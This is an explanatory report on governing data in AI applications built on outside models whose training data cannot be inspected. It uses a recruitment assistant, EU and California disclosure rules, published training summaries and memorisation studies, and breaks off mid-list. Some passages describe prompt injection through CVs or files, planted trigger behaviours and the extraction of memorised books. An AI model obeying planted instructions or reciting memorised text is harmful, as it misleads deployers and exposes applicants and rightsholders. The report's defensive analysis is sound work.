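# Data governance for AI systems built by prompting and retrieval on models whose training data cannot be inspected

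## What is left to govern when the model arrives already trained?

Data governance is the set of rules and responsibilities by which an organisation decides who may use its data, for what purpose and for how long. The practice developed for databases, but many organisations now also run software built on a large language model, a program that produces text and that another company, the model provider, has trained on trillions of words. The deployer, which builds and runs an application on the model, usually cannot see the training data. It controls the material it adds: instructions, reference documents, sometimes a few thousand examples for further training, and the results of programs that the model can call. So far, it is only partly known how far that material determines what the application does, how much still comes from the unseen training data, and what evidence a deployer can get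 about that data.

### Governing a record

IEEE's overview *Data Governance* distinguishes governance from data management, which covers the mechanics of storing and retrieving data. Governance determines who has authority over the data, which rules apply to it and how the organisation keeps it fit for use. It applies from capture to archiving or deletion, and each data domain has a named steward.

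A company's table of job applicants is a simple example of governed data. The head of recruitment owns the table, and its recorded source is the form on the company's careers page. A nightly check rejects incomplete entries, only recruiters may read the table, and software deletes each entry six months after the vacancy closes. An auditor can verify each of these facts without asking how anyone later used the data.

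*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that conventional data governance controls presuppose an object that "holds still long enough to be governed". The book lists four ways in which a system built on a language model breaks this assumption: it produces information that nobody collected, it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, it keeps state from earlier exchanges that shapes later ones, and its output can become an action, such as a payment or a message, whose consequences return as new data. The book's proposed remedies use its own vocabulary, which no standard has adopted, but its diagnosis does not depend on that vocabulary.

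The largest dataset behind a deployer's application belongs to someone else. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that teams used to curate data for one problem, such as approving loans, and train a model on it. Governing the model was then almost the same job as governing its use. A general-purpose model serves thousands of uses that its provider did not foresee, so the deployer has to govern its own use of a model whose training data it did not govern.

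### How a provider makes a model

A model consists largely of numbers called weights. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Software runs text from a huge corpus through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of one) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. The provider then trains it to do so in post-training, which typically combines examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards answers that pass a check.

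The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the sizes of the stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then training on another 50 to 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data against 11.2 trillion in the earlier stages. The volume of data is a poor guide to its influence, because post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant with this small fraction of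 the total.

The training stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare the model for the next stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists four recent coding models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2, whose makers added hundreds of billions of tokens of midtraining data. In the paper's own experiment, a model midtrained on 500 billion tokens scored 3.5 to 7 points higher on three software-engineering benchmarks than the same model without those tokens, after identical fine-tuning. A deployer that asks a provider only about the web corpus and the safety training would therefore miss a dataset with measurable effects.

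### What the deployer adds

Imagine a company that builds a recruitment assistant on a model from an outside provider. The assistant reads CVs, consults the company's hiring policies, ranks the applicants for a vacancy and can send interview invitations. It has these parts:

- a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, which sets out the criteria for ranking and asks for reasons;
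- a retrieval corpus of hiring policies, from which search software fetches the passages that bear on a recruiter's question;
- two tools, one that looks up CVs and records in the applicant database and one that sends invitations;
- 2,000 ratings that recruiters gave to past applicants, which the company may use as a fine-tuning set, training the existing model a little further on them.

At a guess of 500 tokens per rating, the ratings amount to a million tokens, about one six-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

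Everything on this list except the fine-tuning set acts through the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer, and leaves the weights unchanged. The context may hardly change while the model answers a single question. An agent, however, is a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools along the way, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) stresses that software repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses its context. If the recruitment assistant ranks forty applicants, it may make forty database calls, each of which adds text written by an applicant to the context.

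Some applications also have a stored memory. *How Claude remembers your project*, documentation for Anthropic's Claude coding tool, describes notes that the model writes for itself and that the tool loads at the start of later sessions. The tool deletes old session transcripts on a schedule but keeps the notes until the user or the model edits or deletes them. In a recruitment assistant, a note that one manager likes candidates from a certain university could influence rankings for years. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that most organisations have no retention rule for remembered information, "because nobody decided to store it".

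### Where the training data enters

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the context and the weights. With the context split into the parts of the recruitment assistant, the distribution is

p(y | s, u, r, t; θ)

where y is the output, s the system prompt, u the user's input, r the retrieved text, t the tool output and θ the weights. Stored memory, where an application has one, counts as retrieved text. The model produces an answer token by token, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

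p(y | s, u, r, t; θ) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, s, u, r, t; θ)

Each token depends on the whole context and the tokens already written. Once an answer begins "The strongest applicant is Ms Okafor because", the rest will mostly give reasons for that choice.

The training data enters the formula only through the weights θ, which appear in every factor of the product. Cleaning the retrieval corpus or rewriting the system prompt can change how much a tendency in the weights affects a given answer, but it does not remove the tendency. An inherited influence is an effect on the application's behaviour that comes from the provider's training and not from anything the deployer added. Fine-tuning does alter θ, but it starts from the values that the unseen data produced. The EU AI Act's definition of training data likewise covers data used to fit a system's parameters, but not text that only enters the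 context.

The deployer chooses the system prompt (s) outright but has less control over the retrieved passages (r) and tool results (t). It decides which policies go into the corpus and which database the tool queries, but search software selects the passages and applicants write the CVs. The model also doesn't keep the four inputs separate as the formula does. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the context as "one undifferentiated sequence" in which the model does not distinguish system prompt, user text and retrieved documents by kind. The model can therefore follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

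### Who controls, sees and changes what

What is left to govern depends largely on how the company gets its model. It may send requests to a closed model on the provider's computers, or it may download the weights and run the model itself. The last column of the table assumes that the company uses its own machines.

| Data source | Who decides what goes in | Closed model behind an interface | Downloadable weights |
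|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining data | Provider | Only the provider can see or change it | The same, unless the provider also publishes the data |
| Post-training data | Provider | Only the provider can see or change it | The same, but the deployer can train the model further and weaken its effects |
| Weights | Provider, through training | Only the provider sees them; it can update or retire the model; the deployer changes them only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | The deployer can inspect, retrain or freeze its copy |
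| Fine-tuning set | Deployer | The deployer sees and edits it; the provider receives a copy to run the training | Deployer only |
| System prompt | Deployer | The deployer sees and edits it; the provider receives it and may log it | Deployer only |
| Retrieval corpus | Deployer selects; others often write | The deployer sees and edits it; the provider receives the passages fetched | Deployer only |
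| User input and tool output | Users, applicants and outside systems | The deployer can see and filter it; the provider receives what passes | The deployer can see and filter it |
| Stored memory | Often the model itself, under the deployer's rules | The deployer sees and edits its own store; the provider controls its own caches and logs | Deployer only |

Darapaneni and colleagues note that the deployer of a closed model governs the provider's logs through the contract, with clauses on how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may train on it. Downloading the weights removes this dependence on the provider, but the deployer must then manage patches and provenance, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards added in post-training.

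Vendors can also withdraw a customer's ability to change a closed model's weights. Google Cloud has offered fine-tuning for its closed Gemini models, in which the customer supplies labelled examples and the service adjusts the weights. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve equivalent. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will shut down when their base models do. A company with 2,000 ratings that has never used the service therefore cannot use self-serve fine-tuning on an OpenAI model, however good its data.

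A small group of fully open models is an exception to the pattern in the first two rows. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents a Swiss public project whose training datasets anyone can download and audit. The paper notes that the most capable models are usually available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest open releases typically publish weights without the data. It also acknowledges that fully open models still trail the strongest open-weight models in capability, so a deployer that insists on inspectable data must currently accept weaker performance. The size of the data also limits inspection. The first Apertus version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which a team can search and sample but not read in full.

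The old controls still apply to data the company owns. Darapaneni and colleagues say that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet, a structured record of why and how the data was collected, what it contains and which uses it suits. The company can write a datasheet for its 2,000 ratings this week, but it cannot write one for the provider's corpus. Providers vary widely in how much they disclose about their training data.

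Deletion is limited in a similar way. If an applicant asks for erasure, the company can remove the database record, any passages copied into a search index and any stored answers that cite them. But if it has fine-tuned a model on that applicant's rating, these deletions don't remove the rating's effect on the model's weights. Darapaneni and colleagues see only two ways to do that, retraining the model or "unlearning", a family of techniques for removing the effect of particular examples. They regard unlearning as a research result rather than a working control. Their default rule is to keep personal data out of fine-tuning, so the company would have to remove whatever identifies the applicants from the ratings or leave the ratings unused.

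### Steering, limiting and knowing

A single set of controls covered the applicant table. The record of origin showed where the data came from, the access list restricted what people could do with it, and the company could prove both from the logs. With a bought-in model, governance may provide knowledge of where data came from, some influence over what the system does, a limit on what it can do, or evidence of what it does, but having one of these does not guarantee having another. The company can know the author and date of every hiring policy and still be unable to explain why the assistant ranked one applicant above another. It can also cap the number of invitations per day while knowing nothing about the training data.

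Steering and limiting are the easiest to confuse because both can start from the same rule. Suppose the company wants no invitation to go out without a recruiter's approval. It can write that rule into the system prompt. This is a steering control, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely without ruling any out. If the instruction cuts the chance of an unapproved invitation from one in ten to one in a thousand, an assistant that handles 5,000 applications a year will still send about five unapproved invitations. The company can instead have the program that sends invitations check for a recorded approval and send nothing without one. This is an enforced limit, a restriction that ordinary software outside the model applies regardless of what the model produces.

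Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own coding tool. Its documentation calls instruction files "context, not enforced configuration", while the client software enforces settings regardless of the model's output. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) adds that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that absolutely must not happen. The model follows such a rule most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions. This admission carries some weight because a company has little reason to understate how reliably its product follows instructions, but the guidance gives no failure rates. It also warns that some of the tool's checks only look like limits. They run at a fixed point but ask a model for the verdict, so they are only as dependable as that model's judgement.

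Enforced limits work only where someone can write the condition down as a rule. Software can verify that an approval exists, or delete dates of birth from records before they enter the context. It has no comparable test for whether a ranking is fair, or whether the assistant marks down career breaks because of something in its pretraining corpus. For these questions, the company can steer the assistant through the prompt, the policies and perhaps the ratings, and it can gather evidence. Because it cannot inspect the training data, the only method available is the one Piorkowski and colleagues describe for undisclosed corpora, which is to prompt the model many times and look for the problem across the outputs.

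## What can a deployer find out about a model's training data?

Providers tell customers only a small part of what they know about their training data. Model cards accompany most releases but usually reveal less than the other sources. EU law now requires providers to publish a summary of the training data and to give a separate file to companies that build on the model, and a few developers publish the data itself. The company behind the recruitment assistant would want to learn from these sources how much of the data concerns hiring, which countries' labour markets it covers, and whether the provider paid recruiters to write example assessments of candidates.

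### Model cards and the Transparency Index

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields on safety. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard form that they had trained a model on another model's output. Without that disclosure, a deployer cannot tell whether the model's way of refusing requests comes from its own developer or from an upstream system. Popular models were no better documented. Download numbers explained less than one per cent of the variation in how often the cards mentioned governance topics.

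Providers of closed models often publish "system cards", which mostly report tests of the model. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* noted in March 2026 that some companies' model documentation contained only a paragraph or two about training data.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about a flagship model. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports for the December 2025 edition, and the index team prepared reports for another six. The team used AI agents to look for information and checked each item by hand. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 40.69.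 IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

Training data remains one of the weak areas of model transparency. Stanford CRFM's 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* calls it still "opaque", and companies scored poorly on subjects such as copyright and licences in the two earlier editions. The overall scores of OpenAI, Meta and Mistral fell by 14, 29 and 37 points from the previous edition, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the 2025 edition added indicators, including some on how companies acquire data. The scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which came out before the EU's disclosure rules applied.

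### What the EU requires providers to publish

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even an open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. A provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.

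The summary must cover every training stage, from pretraining to post-training, but not documents that the model only retrieves while running. The Commission says one aim of the summary is to let companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination, for example in a recruitment assistant.

However, the level of detail is low. For text, the provider selects one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus of 2 billion. Providers need not disclose the proportions of different sources. They must describe demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

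Requirements also differ by source. A provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data it used for a given type of content. For websites it crawled itself, it must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by volume of content. This rule doesn't cover pages the provider got from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, because that counts as a public dataset. For licensed data, the provider only has to confirm that licences exist and say whether they cover text, images, audio or video.

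The Commission defends these limits as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own template, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges. For a deployer, the loss of detail on composition matters more. The deployer of a hiring tool learns little about it from knowing that the corpus exceeds 10 trillion tokens, but would have a better idea of what to test if they knew that most of the corpus's employment text came from American forums.

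California has a comparable law, AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that it requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets. The summaries must cover details including the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain personal information, but can give the datasets' size in general ranges. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI company xAI had sued to block it days earlier, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

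### Three published summaries

The table lists the main answers from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | Google: Gemini 3 Pro family |
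|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Names Common Crawl | Names Common Crawl; mentions others on GitHub and Hugging Face | Names none |
| Websites crawled | Categories, such as patent repositories and legal resources | Categories, such as reference and mathematics sites | Categories, such as educational and government sites |
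| Crawling period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Gives only a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Gives types of model, no names | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed others |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Feedback, and sessions that users allow it to use | Google products, including Gemini chats |
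| Other sources | Examples of knowledge work by experienced professionals | Physical texts | Data from Google's business operations and workforce |

None of the three companies lists the domains it crawled. Their lists of public datasets also look incomplete. If no dataset exceeds 3 per cent of the public data of its type, there must be at least 34 datasets, because 33 could supply at most 99 per cent. OpenAI reports using public image, audio and video datasets but names none. Either it used at least 34 of each type, none of them large, or it left out datasets that it should have named. The same is true of Google's text data, for which it names no datasets.

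Some answers depart from the Commission's form. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI added an "Other" box to the "Yes" and "No" options and described partnerships that "may include" access to non-public content. The first version of Google's completed form covers at least eight models and is dated 2 July 2026, at least seven months after the model family launched in November 2025.

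The recruitment company would still learn from OpenAI's summary that GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on text generated by earlier GPT models, so it may have picked up their quirks. The company would also learn that professionals created examples of office work for training, but OpenAI doesn't give their occupations. If they included recruiters, their judgements about candidates could directly affect the assistant's rankings. The company would not find answers to its questions about hiring text or labour markets in any of the three summaries.

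Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab grades the published summaries for transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The best grades go to small developers with open data, such as the French company Pleias. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who developed the method, point out that the AI Office gives no guidance on how to judge a summary's usefulness. The grades therefore rest on the lab's own standard, which gives much weight to the needs of copyright holders. A deployer worried about discrimination might rank the summaries differently.

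The lab had found 80 summaries by 2 December 2026 and considered another 46 missing. The second figure is preliminary and depends on how summaries are counted. For example, the lab lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google includes it in the family summary. The list also includes four IBM Granite 4 releases, although IBM ranked first in the Transparency Index with an earlier Granite model. A deployer should therefore check the documents for the exact model version it plans to use rather than rely on the company's general reputation for openness.

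### What customers receive and what only authorities see

The AI Act also requires documents that the provider need not publish. Annex XII lists the information that a provider must make available to companies that integrate its model into their own systems. Annex XI describes a fuller file, which the provider must give to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The two lists differ most on data:

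| Information about training data | Companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Authorities on request (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Type and provenance | Yes | Yes |
| Curation methods | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points, their scope and main characteristics | No | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases | No | Yes |

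The recruitment company would most want the information in the last row. The provider may have measured how its corpus describes women who return to work after a career break, but if it has to share the results at all, it has to share them only with the authorities. Under Annex XII, the company does get some useful information, including the model's maximum input length and the technical requirements for integrating it. The information must also let the company understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet its own legal duties, though the provider may protect trade secrets.

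The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can sign to show compliance, combines both lists in one Model Documentation Form. The form indicates whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories also commit to answering those companies' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their public summaries that they have signed the Code. A deployer can therefore cite the form in a written request and keep the answer or refusal as a record of what it tried to find out.

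A company that downloads an open model may have a weaker claim to information. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Act exempts providers of models under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties. The exemption covers the Annex XII file, except for the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Where the exemption applies, the company could inspect the model's weights but would have no right to ask how the developer curated the data, although it would still be entitled to the public summary.

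The company could in principle acquire such duties itself. Paul, Weiss reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a business that fine-tunes a model counts as the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The business then has to summarise only the data it added. Fine-tuning on the recruiters' 2,000 ratings would use far less computing power than that.

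### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish a summary has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December the number had doubled. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines led providers to publish summaries, though it did less to improve their content. In August, the lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version.

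The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the training-data form. Some developers of the most advanced models received other requests about security, monitoring and access for outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients.

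If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. Fines for breaching the disclosure duty itself can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But better enforcement may not give deployers the answers they need, because the AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the template properly, not whether a particular work was in the corpus. A provider can also complete every field without disclosing the mix of sources.

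Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office if the model's provider fails to publish a summary or to supply the information it owes them, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint must include reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. It cannot be anonymous, although the Commission promises confidentiality. The recruitment company can use this channel if its provider ignores a request for the Annex XII information, but the channel does not entitle the company to anything from Annex XI.

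### Models with public training data

Some developers publish the corpus itself. Besides Olmo 3, the main examples are the Swiss Apertus models and Comma, which EleutherAI and its partners trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text. Anyone can search these datasets for a company's name or count the documents in a given language. *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, a 2025 paper on searching such corpora, argues that web data inevitably contains problematic content, such as private and intentionally misleading information. With a public corpus, a deployer can look for such material itself.

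Slides on Apertus by Schlag (2026) show the kind of detail that can be available. The developers used only public, versioned data, mostly from Common Crawl, and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. This reduced the English data by 8 per cent and the data in other languages by 4 per cent. The loss in volume is small, but the removed pages may include a disproportionate share of well-edited text.

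Fully open models are generally less capable, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also tend to be modest in size. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) lists versions of Apertus 1.5 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The first Comma models had 7 billion and performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of that size from 2023. General benchmarks matter less to the recruitment company than performance on its own task, so it could run an open model and a closed one on the same past applications to see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the open one.

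The Allen Institute for AI also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that links an Olmo model's answers to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and rarest, and retrieves documents that contain them. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole answer. A precomputed index lets it search trillions of tokens, including the post-training examples, in seconds.

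### Why a matching document is not a cause

Suppose the recruitment company runs its assistant on an Olmo model, and the assistant writes that a two-year career break "raises questions about commitment". OLMoTrace finds the phrase on forty career-advice pages. Thousands of other pages may express the same view in different words, so the assistant might have written the same sentence even if the developer had deleted those forty pages before training.

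To claim that documents caused an answer is to claim that the answer would have been less likely without them. With C for the whole training corpus, D for the suspect documents and θ(C) for the weights that training on C produces, their effect on the probability of answer y in context x is

effect(D) = p(y | x; θ(C)) − p(y | x; θ(C without D))

Searching the corpus identifies candidates for D but doesn't measure either probability. The company can compute the first probability by running the model. Computing the second would require retraining the model without D, and repeating this for every suspected set of documents. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so a small difference between two runs is weak evidence of D's effect. Some methods estimate this effect without retraining, but they rely on approximations that are hard to check on large models.

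Word-for-word matching also misses influences that don't show up as copied text. If the assistant ranks an applicant twelfth out of forty, the number twelve matches countless documents that don't explain the ranking. The ranking may reflect a faint association spread over millions of pages, or a preference for confident self-description that the model learned from post-training ratings. To find out whether career breaks affect the rankings, the company would have to give the assistant pairs of CVs that differ only in the break, which it can do just as well with a closed model.

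## What from the training data reaches the finished application?

The direct way to trace a behaviour to its source is to retrain the model on different data, which takes a lot of compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, and each training run took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. Outside researchers can usually study only the outputs of the much larger commercial models that most deployers use.

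The table groups the influences an application inherits from training data by what training leaves in the model's weights. The last column gives the best evidence that each influence comes from the data.

| Inherited influence | What training leaves in the weights | Best evidence of its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text and personal data | A passage that the model can reproduce almost word for word | Long passages of output that match a known text |
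| Outdated knowledge and factual errors | A fact that used to be true, a false statement, or a gap | Weaker results on material newer than the training data |
| Political and cultural leanings | A tendency towards views that are common in the corpus | Correlation between training documents and model answers |
| Flaws in code | Habits learned from faulty programs | Some experiments with cleaned data, many weaker comparisons |
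| Dispositions | An expectation of how an AI assistant behaves | Experiments that changed the pretraining data |
| Planted behaviours | A response to a trigger that an attacker chose | Experiments that added planted documents |

Post-training can remove an influence of the training data, hide it or leave it unchanged. A hidden influence no longer shows in ordinary use but is still in the weights, so an unusual prompt or further training can bring it back. A deployer that only looks at ordinary outputs cannot tell a hidden influence from one that has been removed.

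### Memorised text and personal data

Coincidence can explain why a stock phrase about career breaks matches forty web pages, but not why a model reproduces a long passage from a novel. Researchers usually call a text memorised only if at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, match. If a model gave each of those tokens a 50% chance, it would produce the whole passage less than once in a thousand trillion attempts.

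Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model, given the text before it, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. A deployer can therefore infer little from a model's average rate of memorisation about whether it has memorised a particular text.

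Those models had been through pretraining only. Commercial products add post-training and filters that are meant to stop a model from reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. They are also close to a worst case, because the team mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised. Even so, most experiments on books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. All four models are now more than a year old, and the figures don't apply to their successors.

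Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after post-training, so researchers can measure directly how post-training affects memorised text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, measured the share of a book's words that appeared in matching stretches of the model's output. The share reached 92 per cent for the pretrained model and fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent after Meta's post-training. When the team fine-tuned the model on other books, the share rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

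Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes these percentages because the measure counts matches as short as five words, which can arise by chance or from hints in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown for three commercial models gives this objection some support. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6 per cent of the matched words were in stretches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in stretches of 50 or more. They report controls that put the chance level well below their results, but these compare the test books with unrelated ones. Cooper asks instead for a run on books published after the model's training, which would show how high the measure gets on text the model cannot have seen.

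Both sides agree that fine-tuning can bring back text memorised in earlier training, which is the point that matters most to a deployer. Cooper also accepts that some of the long passages in the disputed paper are genuine. Post-training therefore at least partly hides memorised text and doesn't reliably remove it. If the recruitment company fine-tunes a model on its 2,000 ratings, it should repeat any check for copied text afterwards.

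In the recruitment assistant, memorised text might appear as a copyrighted aptitude question in an interview plan, or as a detail about an applicant that is not in the CV. Text that has been copied many times is probably the most likely to appear. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between their measure and a book's popularity. By analogy, a model is more likely to recall the biography of a well-known executive than that of an applicant with one web page, but a result about novels does not guarantee that applicant's privacy. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on code models, cites work that extracted 1,076 apparently real secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys, but could not establish where in the training data they came from.

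### Outdated knowledge and factual errors

A model's training data ends at some date and usually contains more old material than new on the same subject. The effect is easy to see in code because software libraries change on known dates. In a benchmark on the programming language Rust, cited by He and colleagues, models solved 56.1 per cent of tasks at the first attempt when the tasks fell within their prior knowledge, and 32.5 per cent when they did not. Newer features may also be harder, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Models also call functions that no longer exist, such as those in a Python 2 module that Python 3 dropped.

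Employment rules change on known dates too. Suppose that in March 2026 a country bans employers from asking applicants about previous salaries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro models, whose knowledge ends in January 2025, would have learned from years of career advice that treats the question as normal, but not from anything about the ban. Post-training adds the new rule only if the provider's later data contains it, and the old advice stays in the weights either way. The company can add the current rule to its hiring policies, but the assistant may still suggest the old question if it hasn't retrieved the relevant passage.

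Other factual errors are harder to trace. False answers can come from false documents, but also from gaps in the training data that the model fills with something plausible. He and colleagues cite a study in which code models recommended nonexistent software packages about 10 per cent more often on recent topics. An invented package name often has no source document to delete. In recruitment, a model might similarly give a confident but invented description of a vocational certificate introduced last year. Removing false statements from the corpus wouldn't prevent this error, and post-training could at most teach the model to respond that it lacks information about the certificate.

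### Political and cultural leanings

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses classifiers to label open models' training documents by political leaning and by stance on eight policy issues, then compares those labels with the models' answers. The three model families it covers have no training corpora in common, so the skew it finds cannot come from one shared dataset alone. The pretraining corpora contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the post-training sets.

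This is better evidence than a questionnaire put to a closed model because it connects the answers to actual documents, but it is still a correlation. A corpus with more articles from one political side may also differ in countries, subjects and writing style, and only retraining could separate these effects. Pretraining includes more political text than post-training, but this does not show which stage matters more, since post-training has a large effect for its size. It therefore remains unclear whether post-training removes political leanings, hides them or adds its own, and the answer may vary between providers.

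One case from the review of code models suggests that a model's biases can survive further training on different data. Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on code from GitHub. According to He and colleagues, it wrote code comments with social biases like those of GPT-3, although the GitHub comments that researchers inspected did not contain the same associations. The biases therefore probably came from the general text used in its earlier training. If so, a company could check every fine-tuning example for bias and still get a biased model.

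In the recruitment assistant, a political leaning could affect how it scores a CV that lists work for a trade union or a party's youth wing. A cultural leaning could affect how it reads tone. If most of the career advice in the corpus is American, the assistant may interpret a modest list of duties, normal in many countries, as a lack of achievement. Both examples are inferences from how training works, and the company would have to test for them. Such leanings may persist even when the system prompt tells the assistant to be fair.

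### Flaws passed on from training code

Code is the one field in which many researchers have asked how specific faults in training data relate to faults in the output. He and colleagues found 101 reported links of this kind in 67 of their papers, and 61 of the 101 concern whether the code works at all. The evidence for these links varies greatly in strength:

- In one experiment, researchers kept the model's architecture, the amount of training and the other data fixed, and removed programs that failed to compile. The retrained model wrote more correct code.
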